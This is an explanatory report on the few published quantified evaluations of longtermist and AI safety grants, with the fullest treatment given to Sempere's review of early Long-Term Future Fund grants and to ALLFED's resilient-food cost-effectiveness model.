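# Published quantified evaluations of individual longtermist and AI safety grants

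## What counts as a quantified evaluation of a grant, and which ones exist?

Longtermist grantmaking is philanthropy that aims to improve humanity's distant future, in practice mostly by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Its main concern is now advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the work it funds in this area, from technical research to policy advice and public education, is called AI safety. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where a given sum does the most good. For global health, the movement has GiveWell, an evaluator that publishes its estimates of what charities achieve per dollar, along with the spreadsheets behind them. Longtermist donors have no equivalent, only a handful of calculations, made by outsiders, grantees and, more recently, a forecasting company, that put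 numbers on particular grants or on the organisations that depend on them.

### From donor to grantee

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the best-documented source of small grants in the field. Donors paid into a common pool, and fund managers assessed applications and voted on which to fund. The LTFF is one of several funds within EA Funds, which is housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. In 2026 the managers decided to step back and close the fund. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about a quarter of the remaining balance seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and the rest goes to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience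 Fund* puts the last grant round in late 2026.

Individuals and small groups applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) by describing a project and requesting a sum. One manager, the principal investigator, weighed the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored the application between −5 and +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold. That threshold was 2.9 when the fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* in August 2023. In the year to March 2023, the managers funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of $34,600. CEA ran its own review and due diligence on the grants they recommended, as EA Funds explained when the two organisations merged. After payment, grantees sent the fund a progress report every six months, according to a manager who replied to *Review of Past Grants* (2024),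 a donor's complaint about one LTFF grant.

The fund keeps those reports internal. The public sees a database entry and, for some grants, a paragraph of reasons. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), for example, lists $50,000 for six months of general research by John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. The manager explains that Wentworth's earlier work had consistently impressed him. That judgement may be a very good one, but nobody can check it against a result.

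No one can check whether a grant helped to prevent a global catastrophe. Even if none has happened by 2100, we won't be able to observe what would have happened without a particular six-month salary. An evaluator can observe only a grant's immediate results, such as a paper, a course, a video or a person who changed career, and any estimate of how much these improve humanity's chances of survival is conjecture.

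Even visible results need to be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. The applicant might have done the work unpaid, or another funder might have funded it. A list of failures is also not enough to show that a fund is doing badly. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, a policy known as hits-based giving. This makes sense if the value of grants is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few grants produce most of the total. If one grant in a batch of twenty produces nearly all the value, an evaluator who picks ten at random has an even chance of missing it and reporting that the fund achieved almost nothing.

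### Three numbers for one $50,000 grant

In an invented example, a fund pays $50,000 for a part-time course that introduces forty engineering students to AI safety. The manager who approves the grant expects four of them to take up research in the field. Two years later, five have done so.

The simplest way to evaluate a grant is to score it against expectations. If a fund manager expected a course to produce four researchers and it produced five, it did better than expected. Such a score needs no common unit, so an evaluator can put a research paper, a meeting house and a video channel on the same scale. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere used quick web searches to sort early LTFF grants by whether they had done better than expected, about as well, or worse, with a separate category for grants about which he found very little. The weakness of this method is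 that the score depends on the fund's expectations as well as the grant's results. Had the manager expected ten researchers, the same five would count as a disappointment. An evaluator also has to know what the manager expected. The LTFF's −5 to +5 scores are little help here, because managers used them to judge whether a grant would clear the threshold, not to track its expected cost-effectiveness, and scored carefully only near that threshold.

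A unit cost is the grant amount divided by a countable result, with no expected value calculated. If a $50,000 grant funds five researchers, the unit cost is $10,000 per researcher. If three of them would have entered the field anyway, the grant added two, at $25,000 per additional researcher. Two evaluators who agree on all the facts could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 2.5, depending on whether they count all the researchers or only the additional ones.

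An evaluation can also report either average cost-effectiveness, the results per dollar over all spending, or marginal cost-effectiveness, the results from the next dollar. Suppose the organiser had already spent $50,000 on an earlier group, which added three researchers. The two groups together added five researchers for $100,000, an average of $20,000 each, but the second group added two for $50,000, or $25,000 each. A donor considering whether to fund a third group should care about what that group would add, which the average may overstate.

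Evaluators who find bare counts too crude put weights on them. If one of the two additional researchers seems twice as valuable as an ordinary one, the course produced three "quality-adjusted" researchers at about $16,700 each. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen use a similar unit for videos, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). A QAVM is a minute of video watched, multiplied by weights for the audience, the fidelity of the message and the message's agreement with the evaluator's own values. The minutes come from viewing data, but the evaluator chooses the weights, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

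A full chain continues from the countable result to value for the long-term future, which is what the donor wanted. The Effective Altruism Forum question *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* (2025) illustrates such a result with a $10 million donation to some organisation that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01 to 0.1%. Reaching a result like that for the course requires a figure for how much one researcher lowers the risk. If the guess is one in ten million, the course's two researchers lower it by two in ten million for $50,000. At the same rate, $10 million would lower it by 0.004 percentage points, which is below the range in the forum question. If the guess is one in a million, the answer is 0.04 percentage points, which is within the range. Nothing observable about the forty students would show which guess is better.

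The last step converts risk into value by multiplying two in ten million by the eight billion people now alive, which gives 1,600 expected lives, or about $31 a life. Including future generations makes the cost per life far lower, and the estimate then depends mostly on how many people one thinks will ever live.

All of this arithmetic is Fermi estimation, which means multiplying or adding guessed quantities to get a rough figure. Some evaluators replace the single guesses with ranges, using tools such as Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers, or Squiggle, a programming language. Squiggle was made by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit led by Ozzie Gooen. If the course added between one and four researchers, the cost per added researcher is between $12,500 and $50,000. Giving a range makes the uncertainty clearer, but the range is still based on guesses.

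The evaluations so far were ex post, made after the results were in, but an evaluator can also forecast the same numbers ex ante, before anyone has spent the money. A forecaster might give the course a 20% chance of placing at least five researchers without a certain donor's $50,000, and a 30% chance with it. The grant would then raise the probability by ten percentage points at $5,000 a point, which is a marginal unit cost with probability as the unit.

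In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, produced quantified evaluations of 18 open AI safety proposals, each at three levels of funding. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) points out that an ordinary forecast would mislead the donor, because the decision to give is itself evidence that the project looked good. The company's method therefore compares the likelihood of the outcome with and without the grant. The case without the grant can still include other funding. For Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, the rationales in FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* include about $52,000 that he had already raised elsewhere.

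Because impact is hard to measure, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* forecasts uptake instead. For every proposal, it forecasts whether a named outsider will, by the end of 2028, take a publicly documented action that requires significant resources and relies on the project's new work. The specific test varies widely. For ControlAI, an advocacy group, it is 250 parliamentarians backing its campaign statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI models, it is two leading AI companies or government institutes documenting their use of those tools. Ten points on one test are not worth the same as ten on another, and FutureSearch warns against reading its table as a ranking.

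### The published evaluations

In this report, an evaluation counts as quantified if it is public, concerns an identifiable grant, grantee or programme, and gives a score or figure for what the money achieved or would achieve. The sum awarded alone does not qualify, nor does a manager's private vote.

| Evaluator and date | What they evaluated | Single grants or organisations | Kind of quantification | Tie between evaluator and grantee |
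|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLFED, by 2020 | Its own future work on emergency food | Organisation | Full chain, ex ante, as a comparison with AI safety | Evaluated itself |
| Sempere, 2021 | 23 LTFF grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds | Single grants | Score against expectations, ex post; one grant also as cost per view | Left out five more grants over a perceived conflict of interest |
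| Sempere, 2021 | Longtermist organisations, including ALLFED | Organisations | Steps towards a full chain | Drew partly on colleagues' private impressions |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Student programmes | Programmes | Weighted unit cost, in research years | Runs programmes of this type itself |
| Sam Holton for Arb, 2024 | AI Safety Camp | Programme | Unit cost, per new researcher | Arb's co-founder now reviews grant applications in the same field |
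| Abramovitch and Austin, 2025 | AI safety video channels and podcasts | Whole channels | Weighted unit cost, in QAVM per dollar | Chen co-founded Manifund, which had funded one of the channels |
| FutureSearch, 2026 | 18 open AI safety proposals | Single proposed grants, mostly to organisations | Probability of uptake at three funding levels, ex ante | Makes the tool; shares a funder with at least one applicant |

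Only two rows concern single grants, and only the LTFF scoring looks back at money already spent. The others evaluate a whole organisation or programme. That is usually easier, because a channel has one budget and one viewing record, while a grant may have paid for three months of the channel's work. But the result is little help in judging any one funder's decision. A channel with three donors and advertising income has one average cost per minute, and estimating each donor's share in causing those minutes is a separate problem.

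No outsider has published an evaluation of a longtermist grantee that completes the full chain of estimates. Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* comes closest. It lists the questions that a numerical estimate would have to answer. For ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war, the first question is how likely it is that a catastrophe in the next 50 to 100 years kills at least a tenth of humanity but not all of it. The next is how much such a catastrophe would reduce the value of the future, followed by whether ALLFED does its research well and cheaply. Sempere reworked ALLFED's own Guesstimate model with his own inputs, but he did not produce a figure that could rank the organisations. That would require putting numbers on the remaining uncertainties and converting every organisation's results to one unit.

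The two rows on training programmes count people or their working time. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures output in quality-adjusted research years, which give a strong researcher's year more weight than a beginner's. In AI Safety Camp, newcomers join part-time research teams. Holton's assessment divides the programme's cost by the number of researchers it produced, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki, an online catalogue.

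Several similar pieces are not in the table. *Review of Past Grants* follows up a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game and compares the sum with the children's lives it might have saved, but doesn't estimate the game's value. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* (2025) set out to estimate the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety organisations but produced a typology of them instead. Sempere also estimated the relative impact of ten prize-winning forum posts, which are not grants. He has released code for an evaluation, under the name of the charity adviser SoGive, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre. His reply under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* links to the code but gives no date or summary.

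FutureSearch's forecasts seem to be the only new evaluations from 2026. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), which SoGive commissioned years earlier, addresses how much a funder should pay for a given reduction in risk, regardless of who receives the money. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that include some form of impact assessment, with the first due before the end of the year. These may provide raw material for further evaluations.

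The column of ties matters because the field is so small that evaluators and funders are often the same people. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave FutureSearch $606,600 for a forecasting benchmark (*FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting*). The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports AI Digest, one of the 18 applicants. In 2026, the website grantmaking.ai opened a round of small grants distributed by Manifund, which named both Marcus Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, the co-founder of Arb, as reviewers.

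## How did the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants score two years later?

Nuño Sempere, then a researcher at QURI, published his review of early LTFF grants in June 2021. Ozzie Gooen had suggested the review as they explored whether effective altruist projects could have more evaluations. The LTFF's grants seemed a good place to start because each was a separate project with a known amount of funding and had passed a fairly high bar. Sempere also wanted to see how much he could learn from public information, since involving other people would have required many more resources.

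### Two rounds and 28 grants

Sempere chose the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which gave every grantee at least two years to produce results that outsiders could see. They were the first rounds under a new group of managers, including Oliver Habryka. The previous manager, Nick Beckstead, had mostly funded established organisations and explained little of his reasoning. The new group made more grants, funded more speculative projects and usually gave longer reasons, which an evaluator could compare with the results. Commenters warned Sempere that the fund had changed considerably between 2018 and 2021, so the scores may be a poor guide to its later grants.

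The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants totaling $95,500, although its heading gives the number of grantees as four. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 for 21 grantees in the next round. The managers also recommended two more grants, totaling $48,000, which private donors funded.

The 28 recommended grants were worth $1,018,650. Sempere scored 23 grants worth $803,650 and set aside five worth $195,000, which adds up to 28 grants but only $998,650. Three of the recommended grants were for exactly $20,000, so he may have left one of those amounts out of his sum. The $20,000 gap is too small to matter much, and nobody can trace it without his full list.

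For each grantee, he ran a brief search on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning where many AI safety researchers post. He aimed for 80% of the value of an evaluation in 20% of the time. He wrote an entry with the public evidence, a verdict and his reasons. He showed the entries to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He published only two of the entries, partly to spare the grantees.

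Sempere left out the five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. Some grantees had given him personal information without expecting him to evaluate them. Other sources of bias remained. Gooen, who proposed the review, had received $20,000 and $70,000 in the two rounds for work on forecasting. He also thanks the LTFF as a funder in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. This doesn't show that Sempere scored any grant leniently, but he worked for an institute with a financial interest in the fund's good opinion.

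### The scores

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% | $47,983 |
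| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% | $34,941 |

Apart from averages and rounding, the categories and figures are Sempere's. He gave no verdict on the grants he found very little about. This group had received more money than any other, and its grants were on average about 60% larger than the successful ones.

The fund's success rate depends on how one treats those six grants and whether a grant that merely met expectations counts as a success.

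| What counts as a success, and out of which grants | By number | By money |
|---|---|---|
| At least as successful as expected, out of all 23 | 11 of 23 (48%) | 40.5% |
| The same, without the six grants with very little information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| The same, if all six had in fact succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |
| More successful than expected, out of the 17 with information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 35% |
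| At least as successful as expected, out of all 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |

Counting all six as failures gives 48%, which is too low. Sempere was at first inclined to count them that way, until he followed up on some grants and found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Assuming that the six did about as well as the rest gives 65%, which is probably too high, since people who finish something usually post it somewhere. By Sempere's standards, the true rate for the 23 grants is therefore probably between the two. Measured by money, the range is wider, and a single grant can change it a lot. The largest grant in the April round was $150,000, nearly twice the total for the three grants that fell short of hopes.

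Sempere himself wrote of a success rate of "30 to 40%", which is lower than any of the first three figures by number. He gives no calculation. He may have counted only the grants that did better than expected, which are 35% of those he could judge. Or he may have divided the eleven successes by all 28 grants, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money. The second method would be a mistake, because it counts as failures the five grants he didn't score because of conflicts of interest. Either way, his sentence gives a worse impression of the fund than the table does.

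Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the sort of work they applied for did significantly better. He told commenters that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations, and that conferences and workshops had generally taken place as planned. Most individual researchers had produced something. The ones who had produced nothing seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he admitted that he might be judging the plans as vague because the research had failed.

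The search method may also explain part of the pattern. A quick search will find more about someone with a track record, who already has a website, a forum account and readers who link to new work. A workshop leaves a public announcement even if it achieved little. A colleague of Sempere's who had read the private entries said that few of them were surprising, and that regular readers of the two forums could reach similar verdicts by going through the list of names. That is mildly reassuring about the verdicts, but if reputation was enough to predict them, they may partly reflect reputation.

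### A meeting place in Moscow

One of the two published entries gives the video maker Robert Miles the top score. The other is about Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for rationalists (people who try to improve how they reason and make decisions). The fund had given $50,000 to Kocherga's organiser, Vyacheslav Matyukhin, whose name the fund spelled Matyuhin.

Matyukhin had described Kocherga in 2018 in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a long account that also asked for donations. Kocherga opened in September 2015 as an anti-café, a business that charges visitors for their time and provides free tea, biscuits and board games. By mid-2018 it was hosting 40 to 50 public events a month and running two-day reasoning workshops for 6 to 15 people at a basic price of $320. Monthly costs were around $8,700, including $3,500 for rent, and Kocherga was losing between $1,000 and $3,000 a month.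 Matyukhin had covered most of the losses from his savings, which had nearly run out. He thought $2,000 a month in donations would be enough to be confident of keeping Kocherga open.

He applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to expand Kocherga as well as keep it open. According to the fund, his team wanted to add two people, improve the workshops, and carry out a new community-building plan that included a website where members could arrange their own meetings. The larger aim was to make Kocherga a model for local effective altruist communities around the world. Habryka, who wrote the fund's reasons for the grant, hoped it would bring Russian talent and ideas into closer contact with the English-speaking groups working on the long-term future. His main doubt was that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from Kocherga, although he thought the language barrier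 might explain that.

Two years later, Sempere began with the 2018 account and Matyukhin's LessWrong profile. Kocherga still had a website, but it was in Russian, so Sempere made an exception to his usual method and wrote to Matyukhin. Matyukhin replied that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it became financially independent. Its events had moved to Zoom, with 8 to 12 a week and about 100 to 120 registrations, and the team had run some paid training online. Matyukhin had been feeling somewhat burnt out but was now more hopeful. Sempere concluded that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years before, and scored the grant "as successful as expected".

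The figures support his first point. Forty to fifty events a month is about 9 to 12 a week, so Kocherga was holding roughly as many events in 2021 as in 2018. Attendance was also about the same as before the grant, when Habryka had put it at roughly 100 people a week. But the application had promised growth, and the published entry mentions no new staff and no website for members. The fund's list had also described the project as "an offline community hub", but by 2021 it was meeting online. A stricter evaluator could have chosen "not as successful as hoped for" on the same evidence. Sempere's verdict makes sense if the purpose was to keep a good project going, and if the team isn't blamed for the effects of the pandemic.

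The only direct evidence that the grant kept the business going is Matyukhin's word, and a grantee has reason to give a funder too much credit. His 2018 accounts still make the claim believable, because the business had no savings and was losing money every month. At that rate of loss, $50,000 would have lasted between 17 and 50 months, so the grant could have covered the whole period to 2020 with some left over for other plans. The move to Zoom may also have helped the business become financially independent, because online events need no hall and rent had been 40% of costs.

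About six years after the 2018 discussion, someone asked whether Kocherga was still active. Matyukhin replied that the team had closed the physical space during the pandemic and continued online for about two years. He left Russia after the war in Ukraine began, and the project was mostly inactive from then on. A few months before his reply, the team had shut down the last chat groups and archived the website. He had thought of writing a post-mortem but wasn't sure he ever would.

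Matyukhin also went on to work full-time for QURI, as the software engineer on Squiggle, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. QURI is the institute of Sempere, who had scored the project Matyukhin organised in 2021. By one of Habryka's standards, the move could count as a late success, because Habryka had wanted talent to flow from Russia to organisations that work on the long-term future. The grant may have contributed, but Matyukhin was already writing software and posting on LessWrong before the fund paid him.

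A 2021 score could not reflect any of this. If the grant's purpose was survival, it had succeeded as of 2021 but would look worse a few years later, for reasons no fund manager could have foreseen in 2019. If its purpose was to draw people into the field, it might look better.

### Expected by whom?

One commenter asked whether Sempere had judged the grants against the fund's expectations when it made them, his own expectations, or what one would expect of longtermist donations in general. Sempere acknowledged that this was tricky. He said he would ideally have measured value per dollar, but that was impractical for projects in such different fields. Instead, he had asked whether each grant achieved the purpose the managers gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

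That rule favors grants with modest goals. Someone who receives $18,000 to hold a two-day workshop meets the managers' expectations by holding it. A researcher who receives $30,000 to put AI safety on firmer mathematical foundations and gets a tenth of the way falls short, though that progress may be worth more than the workshop.

It also depends heavily on the evaluator's interpretation. Sempere hadn't seen the applications, only the extracts and reasons that the fund chose to publish. For Kocherga, these include at least three possible purposes for the grant: survival, growth and a flow of talent. Habryka's expectations seem to have been more modest than Matyukhin's. A few months after the grant, in the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) write-ups for the third quarter, he explained that he often funded projects that fell short of his ideal because they were among the few available of a type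 he thought important. He gave Kocherga as an example, as the only promising project of its type in Russia. By that standard, its survival was a reasonable result.

Another commenter objected that a success rate means little when readers cannot see what the evaluator calls a failure. The only two published entries cover grants that Sempere considered successful, which total $89,000, or 11% of the money scored. The same commenter wanted comparable scores for other funders, such as Open Philanthropy or the other EA Funds, because a 30 to 40% success rate could be excellent or dreadful by the field's standards. Sempere's review does not include such scores.

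### When is a low success rate good news?

Sempere found the success rate in his evaluation intuitively disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter, who like Sempere had hits-based giving in mind, had the first reaction that the results were so positive that the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk.

Sempere replied by working out when failure should encourage a donor. Suppose a fund can choose among golden tickets, which are worth a fortune, sure things, which are worth a modest amount, and duds, which are worth nothing. It can recognise a sure thing, but any other grant is risky because the fund cannot tell a golden ticket from a dud. As an invented example, if a golden ticket is worth 100 units and one risky grant in twenty is a golden ticket, a risky grant is worth five units on average. If a sure thing is worth one unit,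 frequent failures should please a donor, because they mean the fund is making risky grants. If a sure thing is worth ten units, the same failures mean the fund is wasting money.

He doubted that real grants are like lottery tickets. His example was GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, whose results he expected to range from slight to very large, with no sharp line between winning and losing. If such an organisation failed repeatedly, he would think less of it. If it had some successes, he would raise his estimates of both its average result and how much its results vary. He compared this to hearing that someone has beaten Magnus Carlsen at chess. The winner could be a player who is always near the top, or an erratic one who has extremely good days.

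The commenter's answer was about which projects a fund picks. Managers who prefer projects that look typical or safe may choose well among those and still miss the outliers where most of the value is. If value is heavy-tailed enough, such a fund could do worse than one that chose its grantees at random, though the commenter thought this implausible for the LTFF. Suppose a donor expected the best fifth of the grants to produce 80% of the value, and later found that they had produced only 50%. Value may be less concentrated than the donor believed, the managers may have been missing the outliers, or they may have had bad luck, which is hard to rule out in a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution.

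Sempere's table cannot help with any of this because it records how many grants met expectations and contains no estimates of the value they produced. The commenter came to the same view and withdrew their first reaction after finding no straightforward link between the share of grants that beat expectations and any of these models.

A different reading was that the fund had been well calibrated, since six grants did better than expected, five did about as well and six did worse, leaving aside the six with little information. This is a fair reading if "expected" means the most likely result, but not if it means the average over all possible results, as it does in cost-effectiveness calculations. A grant with a one-in-twenty chance of producing 100 units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of five and falls short of that nineteen times in twenty. If the LTFF's grants were really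 bets of this type, most should have fallen short of their expected value and a very few should have exceeded it enormously. The even split suggests that Sempere was comparing grants with a typical good outcome, which is natural for someone working from a project description. It could also mean that the grants weren't such long shots.

### Could one grant hold nearly all the value?

A commenter pointed out that the table is consistent with 99% of the impact having come from one grant. If the 23 grants produced 1,000 units of value and one of them produced 990, each of the other 22 could still have done better than expected, as expected or worse, since the managers expected little of them. The largest grant could even be among those that Sempere marked "not as successful as hoped for", if the managers had hoped for 2,000 units, though the commenter thought it more likely to be among those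 that exceeded expectations.

If one of the 28 recommended grants was an enormous success, and each was equally likely to be the one, there is also a 39% chance (11 in 28) that Sempere never judged it, because he set aside five grants and found very little about six others.

One commenter suggested an extra category for grants that did extremely well, because what matters in hits-based giving is whether any grant does that well. Sempere agreed that he should have had more categories, and said ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about the review. An extra category would have helped, but he would still have had to decide how much the largest successes were worth.

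The commenter named Roam Research as a possible candidate, without having thought about it much. Roam makes a note-taking application that lets users link their notes. The fund did support Roam, but not in the rounds that Sempere reviewed, so it cannot be in his table. Roam's first grant, for $10,000, appears in the fund's write-ups for the third quarter of 2019, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) gives the payout date of that round as 31 August. The fund gave Roam another $20,000 in the round it paid out on 22 November. Sempere's title refers to the grantees of 2018 and 2019, but his table leaves out the last two rounds of 2019, worth about $880,000 together, so the confusion is understandable.

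Including Roam would not have settled the argument either. The manager who recommended it cited a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, who said the note-taking method Roam is based on had doubled his productivity. To conclude that the Roam grant was valuable enough to justify all the others, one would need to know how many such researchers there were and what they did with the extra time.

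### The errors

Sempere estimated in the introduction to his *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that the LTFF review contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones. He gave the number of grants as 24, one more than in his table. By his own count, his evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts was less accurate, with significant errors on at least three.

Two serious mistakes in 23 or 24 quick verdicts is a respectable record for someone relying on web searches, but it is enough to change the result. If both mistakes had counted failures as successes, the true number of successes would be 9 (39%) instead of 11, and if both had counted successes as failures, it would be 13 (57%). The two mistakes are also only those Sempere knew about by then. Fund managers who had seen the private entries and any grantees he had contacted could correct him, but other readers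 could check only the two entries he published.

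## What happened when an outsider checked grantees' own claims of impact?

In the same month as his scores for the LTFF's grants, Sempere published a second review, which covered twelve whole organisations. Nine are in the main text, and the three he felt least able to judge are in an appendix. Two of the twelve, ALLFED and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, had already quantified their own impact, and he could go through ALLFED's spreadsheet cell by cell. For the rest he relied mostly on websites, publications and what colleagues told him. He worked on the review for between two weeks and a month, though not full time, and warned readers against basing real decisions on it.

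### The missing steps

Sempere had expected to produce something like GiveWell's estimates, only far more uncertain. He could still have compared organisations using wide ranges. In his illustration, one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value for a given amount of resources, and another between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, but a donor should still choose the first. If both are 90% ranges on a logarithmic scale, the first organisation does better about 85% of the time.

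He got stuck before that point, on the open questions he had listed for each organisation. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, he would have had to say how often its advice changes policy, how much those changes matter, and how likely its work is to encourage an AI arms race. He made 27 numerical predictions for the review, but answered most of the questions in words.

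Even with full answers, he would have needed a common unit. He considered "quality-adjusted research projects", but thought that projects in different fields probably lead to very different results. He also considered the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future, and comparing each organisation with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on longtermism. He adopted none of these. ALLFED had avoided the problem by measuring everything as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, whatever that potential is worth, so its claim was the one he could recompute.

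### What goes into ALLFED's 95%

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, bacteria that live on natural gas, and sugar made from plant fibre. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores enough food for about half a year. ALLFED's director, David Denkenberger, built the model in Guesstimate with a grant from CEA and described it in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018). He was about 95% confident (about 90% in the post's results section) that the next dollar would do more good spent on these foods than on AI safety, and about 60% confident for the hundred-millionth dollar. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, put his own inputs into the model and got about 100% for the next dollar and 80% for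 the hundred-millionth.

The calculation covers a full-scale nuclear war and a smaller shock that removes about a tenth of the world's harvest. For each, it multiplies the yearly chance of the event by the number of years for which preparation stays useful, the share of humanity's potential that the event would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. It then makes a small deduction for moral hazard, in case governments keep more weapons because they fear nuclear winter less. The peer-reviewed version, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), has the fullest list of inputs. It uses two models, one based partly on a survey of researchers and the other on Sandberg's judgement.

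| Average input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall, per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost in a 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
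| Share of the shortfall's loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Gain from the war half, in percentage points of potential | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from the shortfall half, in percentage points | 2.3 | 0.006 |

The last two rows are the products of the averages above them, after the deduction for moral hazard. They only approximate a simulation that draws thousands of values from each range, but they show where the two models differ. More than half of the benefit in the survey model comes from the smaller shock, compared with almost none in Sandberg's. He expected less benefit from the foods overall but was more confident that they beat AI safety, because his ranges were narrower. His figure is not independent confirmation, since both models compare the foods with the same estimate for AI safety.

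That estimate starts from roughly a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity's potential. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, and that a researcher costs $6 million over a career. If the 3% were 30%, AI safety would look ten times as good, and the hundred-millionth dollar spent on food in the survey model would go from six times as good as AI safety to about half as good. The food estimate also depends on AI, because advanced AI is expected either to destroy humanity or to make agricultural disasters much easier to survive. Preparation that stays useful for 5 years instead of 20 is worth a quarter as much.

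Denkenberger's damage figures came from his own survey. In 2018 he asked 31 researchers who study global catastrophes and got seven answers, one of them his own. By the time of the paper there were eight answers. Four were from people affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight were from the paper's authors. The average estimated loss from a nuclear war had risen from 17% to 42%. An eighth answer could have raised the average to 27% at most, so something else must have changed too. The paper used the answers directly instead of fitting smooth distributions to them, which may explain part of the rise.

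The survey also asked what ALLFED had already achieved. On average, respondents to the later version estimated that its work so far would prevent 4% of the loss from a nuclear war and 6% of the loss from a smaller shortfall. That work had cost less than $1 million, much of it volunteers' time. By the same multiplication, these answers imply a gain of about 0.7 percentage points of humanity's long-term potential. In the AI half of the model, doubling the whole safety field for about $3 billion gains 0.16 points. It is hard to believe that ALLFED's papers, workshops and media interviews achieved four times as much as $3 billion of AI safety research would, so either the survey answers are too high or the AI estimate is too low.

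A commenter on the 2018 post asked Denkenberger how the past work could have had such an effect. He replied that he thought the averages were a little high, but that governments might find ALLFED's papers in a crisis and cooperate instead of fighting over food. Sandberg estimated the share already prevented at 0.4%, which reduces the gain to about 0.01 points.

The gap between the 95% and the 60% comes from Denkenberger's assumption that a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the money already spent. If the field has had $1 million, the next dollar is worth a hundred times as much as the hundred-millionth. But companies have spent money, possibly tens of millions of dollars, on developing mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria for commercial reasons. If $25 million of that counts, the next dollar is worth only four times as much. Denkenberger and colleagues mention this spending in a note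 and reply that the first tasks, such as making sure leaders would hear about the foods in a crisis, are cheap and still undone. That is a reasonable defence of the multiplier for the first million or two dollars, but not for anything beyond that.

### Sempere's 50%

Sempere disagreed with ALLFED mainly about how much preparation would cost and how well it would work. ALLFED assumed that $30 million to $200 million would prevent 3% to 50% of the loss from a nuclear war. Sempere assumed that it would take $50 million to $50 billion to prevent 0% to 5%. The programmes in his notes included the Manhattan Project and the F-35 fighter. With his inputs, there was about a 50% chance that the next dollar spent on food would beat AI safety, and a 15% chance that the hundred-millionth would. He endorsed the first figure but said his real estimate for the second would probably be higher.

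He concluded from the 50% that he couldn't trust the original 95%, but also that the case for someone working on the problem was more robust than he had thought, since even a sceptic's inputs gave it even odds. He was less sure about ALLFED itself, because some of his colleagues thought its work was poor.

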